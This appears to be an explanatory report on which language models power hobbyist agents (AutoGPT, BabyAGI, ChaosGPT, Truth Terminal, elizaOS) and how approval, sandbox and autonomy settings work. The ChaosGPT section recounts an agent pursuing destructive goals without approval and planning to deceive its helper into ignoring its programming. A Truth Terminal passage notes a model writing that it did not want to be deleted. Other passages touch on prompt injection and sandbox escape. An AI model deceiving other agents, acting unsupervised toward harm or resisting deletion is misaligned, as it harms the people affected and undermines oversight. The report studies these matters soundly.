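# Which AI Models Run Hobbyist and Personal Agents, 2023 to 2026

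## Unsupervised personal agents and why the model behind them matters

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Since 2023, hobbyists and private users have run agents on their own computers and accounts, and some have given agents access to a command line, a crypto wallet, an email inbox or a social media login with little or no supervision. Which models do these people use? Do the people who delegate most boldly use weaker models that anyone can download, while only careful users run the strongest ones?

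### How an agent works

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the text the model receives (the prompt), runs the actions the model proposes, and stores the agent's memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through one turn of Codex, the coding agent he works on at OpenAI. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

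The model only produces text. The harness acts on that text to change files or send emails, so an action the harness blocks does not happen. The loop also puts tool results into the same prompt as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or message and the agent mistakes it for instructions.

### Caution and capability are separate settings

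Codex users choose an approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask, and a sandbox mode, which ranges from read-only to full access. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists both settings separately from the choice of model. Users can change the network address through which Codex reaches the model, so the harness does not depend on any particular model, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out.

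OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents, keeps its model in one configuration setting, and a user can swap it mid-conversation with a short chat command. The new model can reach the same files and accounts as the old one. OpenClaw's developers advise users to choose the strongest recent model available to them, and to avoid older or weaker ones for agents that use tools or read untrusted text. They also supply a command that searches for free models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models through one account. The command can make the top result the default. It ranks models by image support, tool-call speed, context size and parameter count, but not by how well they resist prompt injection.

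The model can change without anyone choosing a new one. If the configured model fails, OpenClaw can work down a list of fallbacks, and scheduled jobs, which run unsupervised, use the list too. OpenClaw also allows unattended execution on the user's machine by default, and users must opt in to reviewed approvals.

The separation isn't perfect. Some of Codex's caution comes from prompt text about when to ask, which a weak model may follow less reliably. Codex's sandbox also covers only its own shell tool, so tools that a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. Those outside tools, such as mail, calendar and bank, provide most of a personal agent's usefulness.

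Model strength matters more as supervision decreases, because errors compound. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a hundred steps all succeed about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, they all succeed less than 1% of the time. This calculation overstates the problem because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but errors still compound more when no person is checking each step and catching mistakes before the next step builds on them.

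### Ways to get a model

Models are either closed or open-weight. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines closed models as those that have private parameters and that users can reach only through interfaces the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. A hobbyist can pay for either kind by the token (the unit of text in which providers bill, roughly three quarters of an English word), use a closed model through a flat monthly plan, or run an open-weight model at home.

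Users who pay per token do so through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model, one of the most capable publicly available at the time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for that company's frontier model. Small-tier models, the weaker members of a model family, cost far less. In September OpenAI charged 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Open-weight models are cheap too. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a vendor's price comparison, lists that model at 15 cents and 60 cents from its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. Other hosts charge different prices, such as 30 cents and $1.20 at Novita AI.

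These differences matter more for agents because the harness resends the whole history at every step. If an agent makes 100 tool calls while its prompt grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, half of which the model wrote, the provider reads about 5 million tokens of old prompt. At Astra's full input price, those tokens alone would cost $40, but providers discount text they have just processed (cached input), which reduces the cost to $2.

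| Model | Kind | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | The 100-call job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed, frontier | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | about $5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed, small-tier | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | about 9 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight, from DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | about 6 cents |

The last column is calculated from the listed prices, including OpenAI's 25% surcharge for storing new text in the cache. It uses DeepSeek's off-peak rate; TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that peak hours cost twice as much. Even at peak rates, the frontier model costs roughly forty times as much for the same number of tokens, though it may need fewer steps, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

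Customers who pay per token still face restrictions on Fable. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable use for 30 days for safety monitoring, and its safeguards pass many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable Claude models. API customers have to set up that fallback themselves.

A subscription can cost less than the API, where a hundred of those Astra jobs in a month would cost about $500. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists the Pro plan at $20 a month, and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100, with five times Pro's allowance. But a subscription leaves less room to run without pause, which an always-on agent needs to do. Max has a five-hour limit and a weekly one, and Anthropic lets subscribers use at most half of the weekly allowance on Fable. Pro subscribers get Fable only by buying extra credits.

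Whether a subscription plan works in another developer's harness depends on the company that sells it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 1 May 2026 that ChatGPT subscribers could use their plans in OpenClaw, as Tom's Guide's *I followed Sam Altman's tip and signed into OpenClaw* reports. Anthropic's position is less clear. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, use through third-party apps still draws on a subscriber's plan limits, after the company paused a planned change in June. But Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves plan logins for ordinary use of Anthropic's own applications and forbids outside developers from routing their users' requests through those logins.

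Running an open-weight model at home removes the per-token bill, the provider's monitoring, and the provider's power to cut the user off, but hardware limits which models can run. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) gives the download sizes of DeepSeek's two spring models as 865 gigabytes for V4-Pro and 160 for V4-Flash. The later V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) recommends a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 for a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and suggests GLM-5, a much larger model, to users who rent from a host. Agents described as using an open-weight model can therefore differ greatly in strength, and the stronger ones are unlikely to run on a home computer.

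### What counts as incautious

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a choice developers can make without changing the model or tools. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user and illustrate each level with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

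1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a document on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent draft a plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user which literature to explore. The user can comment or pause the agent but cannot take the controls.
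4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on an action that the user marked beforehand as needing one.
5. Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

An incautious deployment is an agent with real permissions (files, a shell, money, accounts) that acts without a person approving each consequential step. Any observer-level agent with real permissions qualifies. The permissions matter because Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act and depends on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that runs all day unwatched but can use only a calculator is highly autonomous but not a concern. An observer-level agent in a sealed test environment isn't an incautious deployment either.

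Classification gets hard at the approver level. A person is supposed to sign off on whatever matters, but the list of actions that need a sign-off may be empty, or the user may click yes to everything, a habit that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes its author sliding into this habit with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He often did not understand what he was approving, grew annoyed by the requests, and began to give blanket permission for many common commands. An "ask first" setting is therefore weak evidence that a person reviewed what the agent did.

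Feng and colleagues also propose a test that takes the model into account. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then increases user involvement until the agent passes a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed sets the agent's autonomy level. With the same harness, tasks and required success rate, a weaker model will usually need more help. An observer-level role therefore gives a weak model more independence than it can use well, though a frontier model may be able to handle it.

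### The claim and its premises

The claim under test is an inference, and it runs as follows:

1. The people who delegate most boldly to agents are hobbyists and private users.
2. Hobbyists run their agents mostly on open-weight models.
3. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.
4. So the boldest delegation runs on weaker systems.

If unsupervised personal agents do tend to run on weaker models, the users least likely to be watching would be exposed to more mistakes with their money and mail. But the most capable systems would mostly work under supervision, as anyone worried about losing control of AI would want.

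Hobbyists are arguably the boldest delegators because they lack the safeguards that organisations have. *Understanding AI* argues that people can control agents much as they control employees, by giving each one access only to what its task requires and reviewing its proposals before acting on them. The essay expects competition to loosen such review somewhat but not end it, since the people who approve big decisions in banks or hospitals face serious consequences for bad ones and gain little from haste. Unsupervised agents would then spread slowly in high-stakes work. A hobbyist has no reviewer or regulator, and narrow access defeats the purpose of an assistant that is supposed to handle one's whole life. Not all companies are careful, though, and the essay gives the example of a video game startup that might skip code review altogether. A reader commenting on the essay objects that a sandbox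 holds only an AI that is not capable enough to hack its way out. If so, a bold user with a frontier model is a bigger worry than one with a weak model.

The least certain premise is that hobbyists mostly run open-weight models. Price and freedom from limits favour it, but subscriptions are cheap, OpenClaw advises users to buy the strongest model, and both open and closed models are easy to connect. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, offers ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the same setup menu as API keys and routers.

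Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but they are not necessarily weak. On tests of hacking ability, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, a modest delay. A small closed model can be weaker than a good open-weight one. An agent running on GPT-6 Luna, for example, would count as using a closed model, even though that model is far from the frontier.

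The conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true. Suppose that 70 of 100 hobbyists run open-weight models and 30 run frontier models. Twenty of the 100 let their agents act unattended, and 15 of those 20 use frontier models. Hobbyists could still delegate more boldly than anyone else, most could still use open-weight models, and those models could still lag the frontier, but three quarters of the hobbyists with unattended agents would be using frontier models. This could easily happen, since people tend to give more freedom to an agent that rarely fails them. The claim needs evidence about the hobbyists who let their agents act unattended.

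### What evidence could decide it

No census of personal agents exists, which leaves defaults, usage counts and incidents.

A harness's default model is easy to look up, and it is what people run if they never change the settings, but it doesn't show how many people switch. A router's usage counts record the models people actually ran through it, but miss use through subscriptions and on home hardware. They also measure tokens, and people tend to use more tokens when a model is cheap, so one heavy DeepSeek user can outweigh dozens of people who run Claude for an hour a day.

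Incident records are the most direct evidence, because an agent that wiped an inbox or emptied a wallet plainly had real permissions. But they over-represent harms that somebody noticed and wrote about, and many accounts never name the model. Those that do may name the wrong one, because an OpenClaw fallback can swap the model overnight, and on 14 September 2026 DeepSeek began answering requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash. Agents on home hardware are the hardest to see, since requests to a local model don't go through a provider, and the number of these agents could double without changing any of the public counts.

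## AutoGPT and the first autonomous agents, 2023

AutoGPT, the first harness to attract hobbyists in large numbers, ran on closed models. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the frontier model. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) counted 44,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub after about a week.

The documented setup for Auto-GPT required paid access to OpenAI's models. In the README for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, published with the April code, Richards told users to set up billing first, "OTHERWISE NOTHING WILL WORK". The only other route he documented was Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which hosted the same models. This is stronger evidence of which models people ran than a default setting usually is, because the documented settings included no open-weight alternative.

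### One turn of the loop

The user named the agent, described its role and listed its goals. Xiao's example is VueGPT, an agent for building websites in Vue JS, a web-programming framework. Each turn then went as follows.

1. **Prompt.** The harness put together the name, role and goals with a fixed set of rules. In the copy of the prompt code on Hugging Face, the rules include a short-term memory of about 4,000 words, an instruction to save anything important to files, and the line "No user assistance". A list of about twenty commands follows. With them the model could search the web, read, write and delete files, run a Python file, start helper agents and send a tweet.
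2. **Plan and self-criticism.** The model replied in JSON, a strict text format that programs can read. A logged prompt from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, has fields for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism and one command. The plan field was where the model broke the goal into sub-goals. VueGPT's plan was to check for a new version of Vue, update to it, and then build the site. Its criticism field held the word "None", although the prompt told the model to criticise itself constantly.
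3. **Approval.** The harness showed the proposed command, in VueGPT's case a Google search for the latest Vue version. The user could type "y" to allow it, "y -N" to allow the next N commands in a row, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model to read.
4. **Action.** The harness ran the command and added the output to the history.
5. **Memory.** The harness also saved earlier thoughts and results, by default in a file on the user's machine. On later turns it looked up the entries most relevant to the current situation and put them back into the prompt.

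AutoGPT kept looping until the model issued a "task complete" command, the user quit, or the harness reached a limit the user had set. A model that got stuck could loop indefinitely if the user neither quit nor set a limit. Codex runs much the same loop in 2026, but it stops when the model returns an ordinary message.

### GPT-4 for decisions, GPT-3.5 for chores

AutoGPT divided the work between two models. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face has these two lines:

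`SMART_LLM_MODEL=gpt-4`
`FAST_LLM_MODEL=gpt-3.5-turbo`

AutoGPT's "smart" model had a limit of 8,000 tokens and its "fast" model 4,000. Richards listed GPT-4 for generating text and GPT-3.5 for summarising files, and the main model could, according to its prompt, delegate simple tasks to "GPT-3.5 powered Agents". Users whose OpenAI accounts did not yet include GPT-4 could start the program with the `--gpt3only` flag to use GPT-3.5 for everything.

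The code does not quite match this description. In a copy of the main loop on Hugging Face, the call that requests the model's next command uses the fast model's token limit, and a programmer commented beside it that the line "hardcodes the model to use GPT3.5". In that version, the weaker model was probably choosing the actions even for users who had configured GPT-4. The copy is undated, and other versions may have behaved differently. Nearly everyone described AutoGPT as running on GPT-4, but that is safer as a statement about the project's intentions than about any particular run.

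### Continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT needed the user's approval before running a command. Adding `--continuous` to the start command removed this step, so the agent ran every command the model proposed. Significant Gravitas advised against using it because it was "potentially dangerous and may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions the user would not normally allow. Later documentation for the original program, now called AutoGPT Classic, repeats this warning almost word for word. Coding assistants gained similar switches in 2025.

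One example command in the README combined `--gpt3only` with `--continuous`, which ran the weaker model with nobody checking it. The example was less reckless than it sounds because it ran inside Docker, software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

Other defaults were more careful. The configuration file turned shell commands off, confined file operations to one folder, and left the Twitter keys blank for the user to fill in. Richards also recommended a virtual machine for tasks with high security needs. The agent could still write and run Python files, and plugins could run any code, including code that stole the user's API keys, which Richards also warned about. A stock AutoGPT in continuous mode was therefore unsupervised but had little to damage. It became a fully incautious deployment when the user also connected an account or turned on the shell.

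### BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time and had fewer features. A technical walkthrough by sudoapps divides it into three agents, each with its own prompt. One carries out the current task, another adds new tasks based on the result, and a third puts the list in order. The cycle repeats until no tasks remain. Fortune (2023) presented BabyAGI as a way to get GPT-4 to act on plans, such as a campaign to gain Twitter followers, rather than only answer questions. BabyAGI also accepted LLaMA, Meta's downloadable model, so its users, unlike AutoGPT's, could choose an open-weight model, though how many did is unknown.

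The best-known AutoGPT run of 2023 is ChaosGPT. An anonymous user gave a modified copy the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos, manipulating people and attaining immortality, switched on continuous mode, and posted a video of the run on 5 April. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It also started a GPT-3.5 helper to research weapons, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. After a plan to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming failed, the agent went back to Google. When Vice wrote about it, the agent had sent two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

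ChaosGPT, the most famous incautious agent of 2023, had a working social media account, and nobody approved its posts. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies its model as GPT-3.5, reached through OpenAI's official API. The video's description, as Know Your Meme reports it, mentions the official API but no particular model. Vice names GPT-3.5 only for the helper, which might suggest that a stronger model ran the main loop, but the hardcoded call in AutoGPT's code makes The Decoder's account more likely. Either way, ChaosGPT ran on a closed OpenAI model, probably the company's second-best at the time.

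### Why the agents did not run on open-weight models

On 11 April, twelve days after AutoGPT's release, a developer called rhohndorf started a fork (a modified copy) that ran LLaMA and models fine-tuned from it on the user's own machine. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. One of these models, Vicuna, was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

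The README of *Auto-Llama-cpp* (rhohndorf, 2023) describes the AutoGPT fork as "more of a proof of concept". The developer mostly struggled with context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) that were too small, or with replies that were not valid JSON, from which the harness could not extract a command. Vicuna kept to the format much better than plain LLaMA but put a stray label at the start of every answer. The smallest models seemed unable to follow the prompt at all. Speed was the biggest problem, because a delay of a few seconds is tolerable in a chat but becomes minutes or more in an agent that prompts itself repeatedly. The fork sometimes worked, which rhohndorf found "really quite magical". It had 384 stars by late 2024, whereas AutoGPT had gained 44,000 in a week. Stars measure curiosity more than use, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

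OpenAI's models also produced malformed replies. AutoGPT included a function, in Hugging Face's *json_fix_llm.py*, that asked a GPT model to repair them. The problem was worse with open-weight models.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Vicuna within the AutoGPT design, using two simulated environments. Each model received only the task as its goal and a description of each tool with one to three examples. WebShop simulates an online store with over a million products scraped from Amazon. The agent had to buy the item that matched a description, and a purchase counted as a success only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price were all right. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The models attempted 50 shopping requests and 134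 chores.

| Model in AutoGPT | Kind | Shopping success | Purchases made, of 50 | Wrong purchases | Chores success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | closed | 24% | 34 | 22 | 48.5% |
| Claude | closed | 14% | 48 | 41 | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 12% | 43 | 37 | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | open-weight | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The purchase counts are calculated from the success and purchase rates that Yang and colleagues published. Vicuna scored zero because it could not reply in the required format. With 50 shopping requests and a single run each, the difference between Claude and GPT-3.5 could easily be chance, but GPT-4's lead on the chores is too large to be chance.

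Among agents with real permissions, the most dangerous models were those just competent enough to act. Vicuna, the weakest model, was harmless because it never managed to issue a command. The two middling models bought something almost every time and chose wrongly about six times in seven. GPT-4 bought nothing on about a third of the requests and made roughly half as many wrong purchases as Claude.

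Yang and colleagues also inserted suggestions from a smaller, specially trained model into the prompt. On the chore tasks, these suggestions were often poor. GPT-4 mostly ignored the bad ones and improved slightly, to 51.5%, while GPT-3.5 got stuck repeating them and fell to 3%. On the shopping task, random suggestions halved GPT-3.5's success rate. The suggestions were not meant as attacks, but a model also has to disregard bad text to resist prompt injection, and GPT-3.5 was poor at that.

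In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison that August. They tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux command line, a database, a card game, ALFWorld, WebShop and web browsing, using plain prompts instead of AutoGPT. For the overall score, they divided each model's score in an environment by the average across all the models, then averaged the eight results, so a typical model scores about 1.

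On AgentBench, GPT-4 scored 4.01, while closed models averaged 2.15 and open-weight models 0.51. The best open-weight model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96, below the weakest closed model at 1.25. In the command-line test, the closest to what a hobbyist's agent does, GPT-4 completed 42.4% of the tasks, GPT-3.5 32.6%, and the best open-weight models 15.3%. On household chores, GPT-4 completed 78% of the tasks and the best open-weight model 12%.

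Liu and colleagues tested no open-weight model larger than 70 billion parameters because their computing resources were limited, but a hobbyist at home would have been more limited still. Their GPT-4 score on the chores is also well above the 48.5% that Yang and colleagues measured in the same game, so the prompts and harness clearly matter too. The open-weight models did not look usable in either study.

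AutoGPT eventually added open-weight options. A later version's settings included Groq, a hosting company, and llamafile, a format for running models locally. The default for "smart" tasks in those settings was GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4.

### What fifty steps cost, and why most runs failed

GPT-4 was expensive. The version with an 8,000-token window cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of reply. Xiao assumes that each step fills the window, with 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of reply:

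- prompt: 6,400 × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.192
- reply: 1,600 × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.096
- one step: $0.288
- fifty steps, his estimate for a small task: $14.40

This is close to the most that fifty steps could cost. The VueGPT reply Xiao reproduces is only about 200 tokens. With 7,800 tokens of prompt and 200 of reply, a step costs 24.6 cents and the run $12.30, so the estimate depends much less on the split between prompt and reply than on which model answered. In the version with the hardcoded call, prompts stopped at 4,000 tokens, which would halve the bill even at GPT-4's prices, and the replies came from the cheaper model. The 400,000 tokens in Xiao's example would cost under $6 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price in November 2026.

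Users usually got nothing for that money. Analytics India Magazine quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who said AutoGPT "just wasted $10 of API access". Xiao collected reports of agents still stuck in a loop after a whole night. He blames the small set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into pieces those commands could handle. Liu and colleagues similarly found that the most common failure across the models they tested was running out of turns, often while repeating the same output. They concluded that even GPT-4 was not yet practical to use as an agent. On WebArena, a test built from working copies of everyday kinds of website, the best GPT-4 agent completed 10.59% of the tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of such tests, cites this result as evidence of how hard complex tasks were.

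Compounding errors explain much of this. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a fifty-step run without a mistake only about 8% of the time. AutoGPT had a field for criticism, so it could in principle notice its mistakes, but the model that made the mistakes also wrote the criticism. Its short memory made the problem worse, because an agent is likely to repeat earlier attempts that are no longer in its prompt.

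The person paying for the agent was the most exposed to harm. Xiao estimates that a GPT-4 call takes about ten seconds, so an agent looping in continuous mode for eight hours could make some 2,900 calls, which would cost more than $800 at his price per step. Real runs would have cost less, since web searches and file operations also take time and many prompts were shorter. The README's advice to set a spending limit with OpenAI was still probably its most useful safety measure.

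Other people were safer, mainly because the agents were so bad at finishing anything. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT was not smart enough to use dangerous weapons and had no access to any, which left it able to do little worse than tweet. It also called the episode an example of the "unilateralist's curse", because if someone one day builds AIs capable of severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for that harm. The lack of means mattered as much as the lack of intelligence, since a far better model with a search engine and a Twitter login would not have had weapons either. But the user who started ChaosGPT had already removed the approval step, and did not need an open-weight model to do it.

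## Crypto social-media agents, 2024 to early 2026

Truth Terminal, the first famous agent on an open-weight model, appeared in June 2024. It is a chatbot with its own account on X, formerly Twitter. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built it on a 70-billion-parameter model from Llama, Meta's open-weight family. Strangers sent it cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars, and developers built more agents that could post, trade and hold wallets. Truth Terminal seems to fit the claim under test, as a bold agent on a weaker, downloadable model, though Ayrey, by his own account, approved its posts. For most of the agents that followed, it is hard to establish which model they ran on.

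### A model trained on what Claude refused

The project began on a closed model, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* recounts that in March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of it talking to each other endlessly, using only prompts, and published the results on a website he called the Infinite Backrooms. Dodge's *Slop World* describes one copy that Ayrey had primed with talk of consciousness and another that he had prompted to simulate a computer, which pulled it out of its usual assistant manner. Of about 9,000 conversations, roughly a third drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas, and one produced a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene shock image from the early web.

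Ayrey then wanted a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude without him, so he fine-tuned a Llama model on his own chats. In Dodge's account, a coding mistake filled most of the training set with exchanges in which Ayrey had provoked a refusal from Claude. A model fine-tuned to write Ayrey's side of those exchanges learns his provocations, not Claude's refusals. The result, which he called a "really funny shitpost-y misaligned thing", was fixated on Goatse and wrote that it did not want to be deleted.

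Ayrey needed an open-weight model for the fine-tuning, because with Claude he could change only the prompt. He told Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, that the fine-tuning mostly brought out material already in Meta's model. His reason was that Truth Terminal's range went far beyond anything he had discussed with Claude.

The size of the training set is uncertain. Some accounts put it at about 500 conversations from the Infinite Backrooms, while Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that it was "maybe 500 megabytes". The two figures are unlikely to describe the same data, since each conversation would have to average a megabyte, or roughly 170,000 words. Walker and Dodge also describe the data as Ayrey's own chats with Claude rather than conversations between two Claudes.

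The Llama version is doubtful too. Sources that name a version give Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. Walker dates Truth Terminal's first post to 17 June, five weeks earlier, so Llama 3.1 cannot have written it. Dodge puts the X account's launch in July, but Walker's date is more precise and fits better with the attention the account was already getting early that month. The first model was more likely Llama 3, released in April 2024, or an older model. Ayrey may have moved to 3.1 later. Ettinger reports in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion…* that the account asked a donor in July for $10,000 to $15,000 to fine-tune its model.

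None of this changes the comparison with frontier models much, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama from the spring or summer of 2024 was weaker than Claude 3 Opus, whose conversations went into its training.

### What Ayrey approved

Ayrey connected the model to a program he calls World Interface, which lets it use a computer to open applications, browse the web, talk to other AIs and read its feed on X. Walker reports that the model could not tweet without Ayrey's input, because he thought full autonomy, though easy to set up, would be "irresponsible". When a draft looked truly horrible, he generated more and chose the one he thought best represented what the model was trying to do. He described this to Agnew as selecting branches. He also felt bound by the output, telling Walker, "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet."

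Ettinger's reporting from October 2024, when the story went viral, suggests slightly looser oversight. Ayrey had the account's login but said he never posted from it himself. He said he monitored the agent in real time and had deleted only two posts, both containing the Goatse image. Deleting a post after it appears is different from approving it first, so the strictness of the approval may have varied. A person was watching either way, and Truth Terminal sits around the approver level on Feng and colleagues' scale. At least for its posts, it was not an incautious deployment in the sense used so far.

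The best-documented decision is the endorsement that made the money. On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of Truth Terminal's posts with a link to a new coin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency whose price depends on attention). Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and compared the answers to see whether they agreed. He told Walker that the model endorsed it "basically in all of the branches", so he approved the tweet.

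A month later GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion, before settling at around $80 million. Ayrey says neither he nor the model created the coin. Holders sent large amounts of it to Truth Terminal's wallet in the hope of more publicity, as is common with memecoins. Ettinger found just under $500,000 in the wallet in mid-October. Walker says its value peaked in 2025, at about $50 million according to one passage and more than $66 million according to another.

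The model did not earn this by trading, and it is unclear whether it could access the wallet. Ettinger could not tell how the agent interacted with the wallet, if at all, and Ayrey was still planning to add a connection that would let the model see its balance. Whoever controlled the wallet likewise moved most of the $50,000 in Bitcoin that the investor Marc Andreessen had sent in July through a series of other wallets. Ayrey says Andreessen first checked privately that the agent was autonomous. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC's questions about this.

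Ettinger's article describes Truth Terminal's posts as output from Ayrey's Claude 3 Opus chatbots and does not mention Llama. Anyone matching agents with models from that week's press would have listed Truth Terminal, the most famous open-weight agent of 2024, as a Claude agent.

### elizaOS and its changing default

elizaOS, a harness for agents that post on social media and handle cryptocurrency, became the standard way to build something similar. It came from ai16z, a crypto collective whose name plays on a16z, the nickname of Andreessen's investment firm. Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *Eliza*, the developers' own paper, date its launch to July 2024. Each agent has a character file with its backstory, its style and the accounts it can use. In early versions that file also named the company that supplied the model.

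The project's documents record which models the harness offered and which came first. The order changed a great deal in two years.

ai16z's *Install Node.js*, setup notes from about November 2024, offered Llama 3.1 in two sizes (70 and 405 billion parameters), xAI's Grok, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the setup for people using cloud services, OpenAI "handles the bulk of the work", and Claude was an optional extra that the agent could consult.

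An undated copy of the README, probably a little later, is more favourable to open weights. In it, elizaOS told users that the bot would download and run a local model by default. According to the local plugin's documentation, that model was Hermes 3, which Nous Research had fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. elizaOS shipped it compressed to 8 bits per parameter, so it took up about 8 gigabytes and could fit on an ordinary PC. It could take in 8,192 tokens at once, about as many as the GPT-4 model that AutoGPT used in 2023. A user who kept the default settings would have run the agent on an open-weight model roughly a ninth the size of Truth Terminal's.

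It is unclear how many users ran models on their own machines. The same README listed an OpenAI key among the settings users needed to fill in, and the plugin came with a warning that replies would be slow without an Nvidia graphics card. Slowness had already held back the Llama fork of AutoGPT. People who wanted an agent fast enough for X probably paid for a hosted model, though that could also have been a Llama.

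By August 2025, elizaOS had moved local models to last place in its order for choosing a provider. According to its *Language Model Configuration*, each provider has a priority number for each kind of work, and an agent uses the available provider with the highest number. For writing text, Anthropic has 100, OpenAI 50 and Ollama, which runs models locally, 10. An agent whose owner has entered an Anthropic key therefore runs on Claude, and a local model is used only when there is no key for a cloud service. The new version also ignored the model setting in old character files, so an upgrade could have switched an agent to a different company's model.

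That order was still in place in May 2026. An example configuration from the same period sets the default to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from the middle of Anthropic's range. By then, elizaOS had centred its local option on its own small models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The most popular crypto harness thus began with a weak open-weight model as its fallback for everyone and later put a strong closed one first. Which model an agent ran also depended on its operator's API keys, and nobody has published a count of those.

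Gao and colleagues put the combined market value of projects that had built agents with elizaOS by January 2025 at $20 billion. Most of that was speculators' money in coins, and none of it measures what the agents controlled. The elizaOS project's own figure for assets managed by its bots was over $25 million.

### The agents whose models are hard to establish

In the table, "documented" means a project's own documents name the model, "claimed" means the evidence is the builder's word, and "unknown" means press and research accounts do not establish which model the project uses.

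| Agent | What it did | Model | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth Terminal | posted on X, received coins | fine-tuned Llama, 70 billion parameters | claimed, version doubtful |
| elizaOS, as installed | ran users' agents | Hermes 3 (8 billion) at first, Claude first from 2025 | documented |
| DegenSpartanAI, MarcAIndreessen | posted and made investment decisions through elizaOS | operator's choice | unknown |
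| aixbt | posted about crypto and answered questions on X | a language model | unknown |
| Luna | virtual companion on the Virtuals platform | a language model | unknown |
| Freysa | guarded a prize fund | a language model | unknown |
| Zerebro | posted on social media | a language model | unknown |

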